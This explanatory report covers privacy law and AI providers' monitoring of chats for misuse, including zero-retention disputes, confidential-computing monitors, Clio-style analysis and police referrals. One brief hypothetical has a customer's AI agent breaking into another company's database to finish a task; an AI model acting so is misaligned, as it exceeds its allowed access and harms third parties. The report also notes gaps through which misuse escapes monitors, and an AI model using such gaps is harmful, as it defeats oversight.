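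EU data protection authorities asked in February 2026 for more clarity about the scope of the exception, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Latvia objected in comments to the Council of the EU that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. Like the other GDPR amendments, Article 9(2)(k) was still a proposal in December 2026. Until legislators agree on a final text, providers are relying on legal arguments that the Court of Justice has never applied to chatbots to scan European chats.

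### Talking to a machine or through one

Europe has a stricter rule for communications between people. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive forbids anyone other than the users to listen to, store or otherwise intercept their communications without their consent, unless a law authorises it. Having a legitimate interest does not exempt a company. The rule has covered messaging apps, internet calls and web-based email since 21 December 2020, according to *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

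A standalone chatbot probably isn't an interpersonal communications service under EU telecoms law, which defines one as a service that lets a finite number of persons exchange information, with the participants deciding who receives it. A chatbot is not a person, and its provider isn't carrying the user's question to anybody else. A recital complicates this slightly by including communications with companies where a natural person is involved on at least one side. But the recital seems to refer to someone who contacts a company through a separate messaging service, which still carries messages between the two. The Court of Justice has not decided the point.

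If this reading is right, the law protects the man's question less when he types it to a chatbot than when he sends it to a friend, even though he may tell the chatbot more.

An assistant inside a messaging app blurs the distinction between receiving a message and intercepting it. If a user opens a separate thread with the assistant, the app's operator can argue that it is the intended recipient and isn't intercepting anything. But if the user asks the assistant to summarise the last 100 messages in a group of five friends, the assistant also processes messages from the other four. The user's consent doesn't obviously cover their messages, and a safety scan of them looks much more like surveillance of private communications. An assistant that read the group's messages without being asked would need everyone's consent. The cautious design is to scan only what users address to the assistant,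 but the monitor will then miss a plan that the friends discuss among themselves.

### American wiretap law

The federal Wiretap Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, forbids intercepting communications, but two exceptions cover most scanning of consumer chatbot conversations. A party to a communication may intercept it, and so may someone with the prior consent of one party, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). When someone types to a chatbot, the company that runs it is the only plausible other party, and users usually consent by accepting its terms of service. Courts have generally held that "interception" means acquiring a message while it is being transmitted, so a reviewer who opens a stored chat the next day is not intercepting it.

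California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 is stricter. It requires the consent of all parties and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. Because the law is aimed at outsiders who listen in, plaintiffs have mostly sued AI vendors that work for other businesses.

In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google, alleging that its customer service software had listened to their calls. Google argued that it was just a tool of those companies, like a tape recorder. The judge let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. Under this approach, it doesn't matter whether Google actually did so. Later that year, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, another federal judge in California let a similar suit proceed over AI software that took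 phone orders for Domino's. Neither judge found that the vendor had broken the law, and some judges treat a vendor as an outsider to the call only if it actually used the data for itself.

These cases give AI providers a reason not to keep chats for safety monitoring. Suppose a phone company's help chatbot runs on another company's model. If that provider keeps the chats for 30 days to enforce its own rules, it is clearly capable of using them for its own purposes. A provider that keeps nothing has a better defence. The phone company can solve the problem by telling customers, before they start typing, that the AI provider will receive and check the chat. But it has to do this properly on every website and in every app, and the provider has to trust it to do so.

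The Stored Communications Act, another part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, matters less for scanning because it restricts providers from disclosing stored contents to others, not from reading them. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbot providers, and Cheon and colleagues leave the question open. The Act applies to services that let users send or receive communications and to services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot looks more like the second kind, but the Act protects contents stored on such a service only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than storage and processing. A provider whose terms allow it to use chats for training or research may therefore fall outside the restriction, which would leave its users with less protection than users whose provider reserves no such rights.

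### Europe's exception for child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case in which legislators have dealt with scanning directly. Companies usually find it by hash matching. Software converts each image into a numerical fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that specialists have confirmed as illegal. This method can detect known images without interpreting the rest of the conversation, but it can't detect new ones, including those generated by AI, so companies also use classifiers.

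The ePrivacy Directive began to cover messaging apps in December 2020, which removed the legal basis for these scans. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives companies' reports, found in *Briefly* that reports related to the EU fell by 58 percent in the first 18 weeks. A temporary exception, or "derogation", took effect on 2 August 2021, but EU reports for all of 2021 were still down 47 percent, while reports worldwide rose by 35 percent.

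Given the worldwide rise, it is more likely that some companies stopped scanning than that offenders sent less. Facebook, which made most of the world's reports at the time, had switched off message scanning in the EU, while several other companies continued. The figures don't measure how many children went without help, because one report may concern an old image shared by thousands of people and another may reveal ongoing abuse. They do indicate that legal uncertainty alone can lead companies to shut down a large part of a monitoring system.

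The derogation lapsed again on 3 April 2026, after legislators failed to agree on an extension. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* announced that platforms could no longer detect such material voluntarily in the EU. But *EU Failure on Child Safety*, by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes the material, said that detection was not explicitly prohibited but had lost its clear legal basis. The recitals of the new regulation support NCMEC, at least for messaging services, because they state that without a derogation or a national law, providers could no longer rely on the GDPR for these scans after December 2020. PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap nevertheless promised to continue scanning, so the second gap may have had less effect than the first.

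Parliament nearly left the gap open. On 9 July its members voted 314 to 276 to reject a new derogation, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026), but rejection at that stage required 360 votes. They instead amended it to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council accepted the change two weeks later, and apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The derogation has applied since 31 July 2026 and expires on 3 April 2028.

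The derogation's conditions show how little scanning of private messages European legislators will tolerate, even to protect children. Under the recitals, providers should use the least intrusive technology available. They should scan text systematically only to detect patterns that point to concrete reasons for suspecting abuse, and the technology should not be able to deduce the substance of a message. Providers must publish their error rates and delete data once it is no longer strictly necessary, at the latest 12 months after detecting suspected abuse. The derogation lifts only the ePrivacy rule, so providers also need a legal basis under the GDPR.

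A standalone chatbot provider doesn't need the derogation if the ePrivacy rule doesn't apply to it. If the rule did apply, a stalking classifier could not meet the derogation's conditions, because it works by deducing the substance of a message.

### Why American law requires reports but not searches

In the United States, a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they actually know about it. The same statute provides that they don't have to monitor users or search for such material. (It defines "provider" using the categories of the Stored Communications Act, so it is also unclear whether it binds every chatbot company. OpenAI detects and reports such material anyway.)

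The statute doesn't require companies to look for material they would have to report. This protects prosecutions, even though a company that never looks will rarely have anything to report. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a government search usually requires a warrant. The amendment doesn't apply to private companies unless they act as the government's agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to private railways that tested their crews for drugs under federal rules, including rules that encouraged tests without requiring them. If Congress ordered companies to scan everyone's messages, courts would probably treat those scans as government searches too. Defendants could then ask courts to exclude the evidence because nobody had a warrant.

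*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how close private scanning already comes to being a government search. AOL's filter matched one of four images in Walter Ackerman's email to a known image of child sexual abuse, and AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). An NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by now-Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent and that it had searched the email by looking at more than AOL had. The ruling didn't make AOL an agent, and other courts have repeatedly held that companies act privately when they scan for their own business reasons. Ackerman's conviction stood because the courts later found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

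In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where courts follow *Wilson*, police may have to get a warrant before viewing material that a provider reported without human review.

### Could a law require chat monitoring?

If Congress required every chatbot provider to scan all chats for plans of violence and report the results to the police, the government could argue that users have no right to privacy in text they hand over to a company. But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people keep such a right in emails stored with a provider, and chats are at least as personal.

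The government could also point out that the Supreme Court upheld railways' warrantless drug tests because they served rail safety rather than law enforcement. That argument would be much weaker for a law that sent results to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed positive results to the police. A compulsory scanning law could therefore increase the number of reports but reduce the number prosecutors can use, and could also put evidence from today's voluntary scans at risk.

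A law would have a better chance of surviving a Fourth Amendment challenge if it required providers to stop their chatbots from helping with attacks but let them choose how and didn't require reports. It would still have to avoid pushing companies too hard towards scanning, because in *Skinner* the government's strong encouragement was enough to bring private railroads' drug and alcohol tests under the Fourth Amendment.

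A compulsory scanning law in the EU would have to satisfy the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The recitals of the 2026 derogation acknowledge that permanent, general and indiscriminate monitoring of all users' communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. Such an interference must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of the right. Legislators have struggled to agree even on compulsory scanning for child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material* reported that a July 2025 draft included mandatory detection orders, but the member states later settled on voluntary scanning, according to Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*. Negotiations with Parliament on a permanent law continue. A law that made providers search chats for planned attacks would be harder to justify, because a known abuse image is illegal wherever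 it appears, while a question about explosives may come from a terrorist, a chemistry student or a novelist.

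## Detecting misuse spread over many conversations

Some misuse is harder to see than the plan of the man in Lyon, who revealed it in a single question. Each request looks ordinary by itself, so a provider can find the misuse only by comparing requests over days or weeks. In 2026 this need came into conflict with the zero data retention contracts that many business customers had signed.

### Why a monitor must keep a record

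Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student or an IT department, but together they may indicate an attack.

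Suppose 10,000 accounts use a model in a month, 1 in 100 asks the first kind of question, and 1 in 100 asks the second. A monitor that keeps no record must either flag everyone who asks either question, about 200 accounts, or flag nobody. A monitor that keeps a record can flag only the accounts that ask both, which would be about one account if the two interests were unrelated. Keeping a record can therefore reduce the number of innocent people whose chats are read by reviewers. In practice the interests are related, because security professionals ask both questions as part of their job, so the monitor would flag more accounts, including many of theirs.

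The record can contain less than the full text. Under its earlier zero-retention contracts, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, and could also store prompts and outputs where it needed them to comply with the law or combat misuse. Classifier results reveal much less than chats do, but they cover only what the classifier was designed to detect at the time. If investigators learn in March what an attack looks like, they can search February's text for it, but February's classifier results may be useless. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some record.

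### The 2026 dispute

Anthropic began requiring data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats. Businesses with zero data retention could keep it for older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones.

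By default, only software examines the stored text. A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers can open it in some cases, such as after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

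Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the same article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on private puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the questions. Anthropic had expected objections, writing in an August risk report quoted by Axios that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

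OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, instead promised that business customers could keep zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across conversations without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was planning to soften its rule. On 1 September the company announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this temporary arrangement to Fable 5.2, released in November, but only for customers' internal business applications and certain approved products. The system had entered public beta by 25 November,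 according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else.

OpenAI had promised to begin its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By November, its developer documentation, *Your data*, listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option and referred readers to a setup guide and an appendix of the white paper. OpenAI therefore seems to have done both, but the documentation doesn't give a launch date or the number of customers using the system.

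### Statutes, confidentiality and competition

Neither company attributed its policy change to an order from a court or regulator. Statutes mattered mainly because they made retention more burdensome for customers. The American health privacy law HIPAA, for example, allows a hospital to give patient records to an outside company that signs a suitable contract. OpenAI lets customers with such a contract process patient data under some of its arrangements even when it retains the data. The GDPR also allows 30 days of retention if the provider can justify it.

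Professional confidentiality was a more direct obstacle. Anthropic reports that many customers work under rules that tightly restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A law firm remains responsible for its clients' secrets if an outside reviewer opens a file. These customers accepted human review of flags but wanted their own employees to do it.

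Other objections were contractual. Businesses told Anthropic that adding another company to store their data meant notifying all their customers and updating agreements. They could have done this, but it would have been a lot of work, which a competitor was offering to spare them.

Competition probably influenced the timing of Anthropic's announcement, which came less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, but it doesn't explain the whole change. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group had spent months working on the design with Anthropic, so the project must have started before OpenAI's preview.

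### How the systems compare

The table compares Anthropic's default rule with the two newer systems.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | In storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, with customer keys as an option for some | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, according to the August preview |
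| What reads the text | Software, and approved reviewers in some cases | Software run by Anthropic or, on some platforms, by Amazon or Google | OpenAI's software |
| What the provider's staff receive | Flagged text, when they review it | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
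| Main exceptions | Longer storage for flagged text or legal duties | Anthropic's usage rules still apply | Suspected child abuse images, and withdrawal of the option in severe cases |

Suppose an attacker steals a developer's login at a hospital group and spends two weeks using the group's AI account to plan a break-in at another company. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the hospital group stores the conversations in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

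If the software finds the pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec writes that the hospital's security team can retrieve the case from its cloud storage or through an API, and that it contains no prompts or responses. The team then looks up the conversations itself, finds that the developer was on holiday, and closes the account.

Private Safety Processing works in much the same way up to the alert. OpenAI then learns the type and severity of the activity the software found, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital receives a more detailed alert and can choose to send OpenAI the conversations, for instance to appeal. Anthropic describes its flags as going directly to the customer and doesn't mention receiving a copy.

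OpenAI also has a version for customers whose text it stores itself, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. For at least some services, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests. Sampling is less intrusive but bad at catching patterns. If an attack shows only in the combination of two harmless-looking requests, a system that keeps a random tenth of such requests will have both only 1 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't publish the share it keeps.

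When OpenAI withdraws a customer's zero data retention, it may use an arrangement called Safety Retention, which allows its staff to read content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can then investigate a customer it no longer trusts, but it can't recover earlier conversations that it never kept. It must also notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is misusing the service time to stop.

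Separate storage could also hide attacks that involve several customers. According to Pogorelec, an Anthropic threat report in September described an operation against about 50 organisations. If one attacker used stolen logins from five hospitals, each hospital would hold only part of the evidence. The monitor could link the evidence only by comparing data from different customers, which the hospitals might not allow. In its announcement, Anthropic promises detection across accounts but doesn't explain whether this includes accounts at different companies.

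### Software has to read the text

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that data employees can't see can still be visible to systems. Software the provider wrote has to decrypt the conversations before it can find a pattern in them.

Encrypting the text with the hospital's own key protects it from a thief who copies the storage, and the hospital can end the provider's access by withdrawing the key. But while the monitor has permission to use the key, the hospital relies on the monitor's design to keep the text private. If an engineer altered the software to copy a sentence from each chat into the alert, the encryption wouldn't prevent this.

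Confidential computing can reduce this risk. The software runs in a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which keeps the computer's operator from looking inside. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. The hospital's key system can check this statement and release the key only to a version the hospital accepts.

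Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such tools give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone, but lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties. A provider that learns of a new kind of attack will want to change its monitor quickly. Attestation proves only which version is running, not that the new version is harmless, so someone still has to inspect each update, or the hospital has to trust the provider again.

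Even a monitor that works as promised reveals some information through its alerts. OpenAI can learn a little about a drug company's research from one high-severity alert about biology, and more from a series of alerts. This is a small loss of privacy compared with handing over the research itself, but a company with very sensitive projects might still object.

The claim that the provider's staff can't read the text is therefore plausible, but customers can't easily verify it. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Storing text anywhere also creates a risk that it will leak or become evidence in a lawsuit.

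### When the customer investigates itself

The hospital is well placed to investigate the stolen login because it is also a victim. Unlike an outside reviewer, it knows who was on holiday, which projects are genuine and whom to call. It would probably also want to know about a dishonest employee.

A hospital's interests are less clear if its own AI agent has broken into another company's database while trying to finish a task. The hospital would benefit from finding the cause, but it could be sued if it tells the victim. And if the customer is a front company set up by criminals, alerting only the customer warns the criminals that they have been detected.

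OpenAI has some protection against this because it receives the category and severity of each alert. It can suspend a customer that generates many severe alerts and can't explain them. But it must judge the explanation from what the customer chooses to share. A security firm that tests its clients' defences with their permission may generate the same alerts as a criminal group, and either could send OpenAI a harmless-looking selection of chats. Depending on how strict it is, OpenAI will either cut off legitimate security firms or miss some criminals.

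Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers that use the temporary zero-retention arrangement, and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. Both companies offer these options only to customers they consider eligible. Checking customers in advance makes it less likely that a front company will get access, but does little about misuse by an established business.

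The provider also loses information about its monitor's mistakes. Reviewers who read flagged chats learn which alerts were false, and engineers can use this to adjust the monitor. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and nobody uses them to train classifiers. Customers could report false alerts, but a busy security team may not bother, and a team involved in the misuse would report every alert as false.

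Gogia, the analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it. A large bank already has a security team that can investigate, but a small clinic may have one IT manager, who would have to look at the alert alongside other work.

The new systems can even be worse for an employee's privacy. If a nurse asks the hospital's chatbot about her own depression and the monitor wrongly flags the chat, a colleague will read it instead of a stranger at an AI company. In Europe, the hospital would also have to justify that review under the GDPR.

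### Is the text personal data for the provider?

A provider might argue that data in the hospital's cloud account isn't personal data for the provider, because the provider's staff can't read it. The best support for this argument is *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a ruling by the EU Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people.

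The Court held that pseudonymised data aren't automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. They are personal data for a recipient that has means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the people. But the Court held that the Board's duty to disclose who would receive people's data had to be judged from the Board's own position when it collected the comments. Since the Board could identify the commenters, it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

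The ruling doesn't help much with ordinary prompts. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes may paste in the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis. The monitor then processes data that identify the patient directly, and moving the file to the hospital's storage doesn't change that. If the hospital first replaced the names with codes, the provider would have a better argument, but an unusual illness and the name of a small town can together identify someone.

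The argument works better for alerts. If OpenAI learns only that one of a hospital's 5,000 employees triggered a severe alert about hacking, it probably can't tell which one, so the alert may not be personal data for OpenAI. The alert is personal data for the hospital, which can look up the login. Alerts that gave each user a separate code would be a harder case, because OpenAI could follow the same unnamed person over time.

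The GDPR can apply to a provider even if it can't open the files. In two 2018 rulings, on Facebook pages and on door-to-door preaching by Jehovah's Witnesses, the Court of Justice held that organisations can be jointly responsible for processing without each having access to the data. A provider that monitors chats to enforce its own rules is therefore probably a controller, even if the hospital stores the chats. The provider could argue that it is only a processor for the part of the monitoring that serves the hospital's own security, because the hospital chose the system and uses the alerts for that purpose. The Court hasn't ruled on such an arrangement.

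### Studying patterns instead of people

Some tools analyse chats and aim to show what large numbers of people are doing without investigating any of them. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a language model describes each group. The tool drops groups with too few users, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst sees, for example, that many people ask for help with code or essays, but doesn't see their chats.

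Clio can reveal misuse that is invisible in a single chat. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search results. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. To stop them, Anthropic had to know which accounts were involved, so its safety staff have used an access-controlled version of Clio that links groups of similar conversations to accounts. That version is much closer to ordinary surveillance, because anyone with a conversation in a flagged group can come under suspicion.

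Clio's privacy protections are also imperfect. *Cliopatra* (2026) tested them on invented medical chats, with an attacker who could add chats to the system and who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom. The attacker extracted the target's medical history from Clio's output in 39 percent of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often real users' secrets leak, because the chats were invented and outsiders don't normally see Clio's full output. But the attack does show that a language model told to leave out private details may still include them.

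Differential privacy, the method of adding random noise that Meta uses when it checks its advertisements for bias, offers a mathematical guarantee. One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the number ε (epsilon) determines the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so a result that had a 10 percent chance without one patient's chats has at most about a 27 percent chance with them.

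In *Urania* (2025), Google researchers built a system like Clio on this principle. It uses noisy keyword counts to describe groups of chats. sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a summary of a Google Research post, reports that Google has also used the approach in practice, to analyse the use of its Recorder app with ε set to 1 for each user. That system runs a language model inside trusted execution environments, so analysts get the noisy totals but not the transcripts.

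A provider can learn from such totals that requests about a certain kind of fraud have doubled, which may justify a new classifier. The totals are much less useful for catching the fraudsters. If 40,000 people ask about tax and three accounts are planning an attack together, the totals will clearly show the tax questions, but noise will probably hide the three accounts. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one user, whether that user is a patient or a lone attacker.

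### Services whose operators can't read prompts

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp are AI services designed so that even the operator can't read prompts. Before sending a request, the user's phone checks an attestation of the server's software and encrypts the request so that only the protected software can read it. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the software for public inspection, including the version that will run on Google's servers.

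These designs hide who is asking as well as what they ask. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google sends requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the requests' origin, and uses anonymous tokens to check that users are authorized without revealing their identity to the AI system.

Google's service had an outside audit when it launched, unlike Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in August. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days on the evaluation but did not examine the confidential computing platform that part of the system depends on. It found that the timing of traffic through a relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the service at once that an attacker would struggle to match a request to a person. The auditors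 also found three problems with the attestation mechanism. These findings are a good reason for similar audits of the safety monitors, whose promises depend on equally complicated software.

A private service can still monitor individual requests. The parts of Google's system that NCC Group evaluated included "AI Safety Modules", and a classifier inside the protected environment could refuse a dangerous request without reporting it to anyone. Recognising the same user a week later is much harder, because the anonymous tokens are designed to prevent this. The operator could let the user's phone store an encrypted history for the classifier to read, but a user who wanted to avoid detection could delete that history.

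This loss may be acceptable for summarising WhatsApp messages, one of the uses that Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes for its system. It would matter more for a model that can carry out a cyberattack over several days. A company that offered such a model through a fully private service would have to rely mainly on refusing bad requests one at a time, which Anthropic and OpenAI now consider insufficient for their most capable models.

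## Reporting users to the police

A provider that finds a user planning to hurt someone can ban the account, but the user can still carry out the plan without the chatbot. Stopping the attack usually takes the police. A police referral is a report that a company makes without a request from the authorities. It gives private text to people who can arrest the writer. The United States and Canada permit such reports and mostly let companies decide when to make them.

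### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young Canadian. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that her messages described scenarios involving gun violence. Reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities, according to *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police.

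On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. paNOW reports that six of the dead were children. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter on 26 February that the company had not referred the account in June because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. She added that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

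O'Leary promised to keep strengthening those criteria with the government and outside experts, and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems, and direct users in distress to local help. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that the company also agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in the office that assesses threats, after a call between Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

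According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months ago", so probably before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention whether OpenAI rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Doing so might have flagged Van Rootselaar's account in time, but only if OpenAI still had her conversations, and privacy law pushes companies to delete such records.

No one knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting, though British Columbia's premier, David Eby, thinks it might have. Eight months before the shooting, the police would have received violent scenarios in which trained reviewers had seen no imminent plan. Judging the reviewers fairly would also require knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

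### The Florida arrest

In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Cheon and colleagues recount that automated monitoring flagged the messages, Anthropic's staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. The police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. According to the headline of one news report that Cheon and colleagues cite, she used Claude as a diary.

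This case was easier to refer to the police than Tumbler Ridge because she had named a target and a weapon, but it is harder to punish. Some laws against threats apply only if the writer sent the threat to another person or if someone else could view it. Florida's law covers threats that a person sends or posts in a way that another person may view them. A prosecutor can argue that Anthropic's reviewers could view these messages, and did. But on that argument, text that the writer thought was private becomes a crime because the company monitors it.

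Cheon and colleagues therefore want a separate safeguard after the referral. Prosecutors would need a court's approval before using a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. They modeled this on an American rule that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still follow ordinary procedures to use the conversation as evidence of another crime, such as an attempted shooting.

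### When a provider may tell the police

The main American rule is the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. A provider may disclose the contents of communications to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An honest mistake doesn't make the disclosure unlawful. The exception covers only communications that relate to the emergency, so a provider that reports a threat shouldn't include the user's unrelated conversations.

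The Florida messages fit this exception well, but Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 did not, at least as OpenAI understood them, because a company that sees no imminent plan can hardly claim to believe there is an emergency. OpenAI might have relied on another exception, such as the user's consent through the terms of service. The Act also has an exception for contents that a provider obtains inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that scans chats for violence doesn't find it inadvertently. Whether the Act covers chatbots at all is unsettled. If it doesn't, the company's own privacy promises are the main limit on what it may disclose.

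Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, allows a company to disclose information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime about to be committed. OpenAI cited its own reporting threshold, not privacy law, as the reason it did not alert the police in 2025.

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the crime has yet to happen. This duty clearly applies to social networks. It is less certain that it applies to chatbots, because a hosting service is one that stores information at the user's request, and a chatbot mainly generates answers.

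Under HIPAA, an American health privacy law, a doctor or hospital may disclose patient information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. They may tell anyone reasonably able to prevent the harm, including the intended victim. HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't normally apply to a consumer chatbot, even one that somebody uses as a therapist.

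### Should AI companies have a therapist's duty?

These exceptions allow people to break confidentiality but don't require it. A therapist, however, can have a duty to act. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

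In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the duty by statute to cases in which a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Many other states have some version of the duty.

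Cheon and colleagues describe the legal scholar Lior's proposal that AI companies could owe a similar duty that is narrow and decided case by case. The best argument for it is that the company may be the only one that knows of the danger. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the duty would require no additional surveillance, because the company has already scanned the chat and had an employee read it. Giansante adds that companies will tend to do nothing if they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients, so she sees no reason to leave AI companies to their own judgment.

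A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a money launderer but usually loses nothing by reporting an honest customer, so American banks file millions of reports a year. An AI company would have the same incentive to over-report if victims could sue it for failing to report a user, but users could rarely sue it for reporting them.

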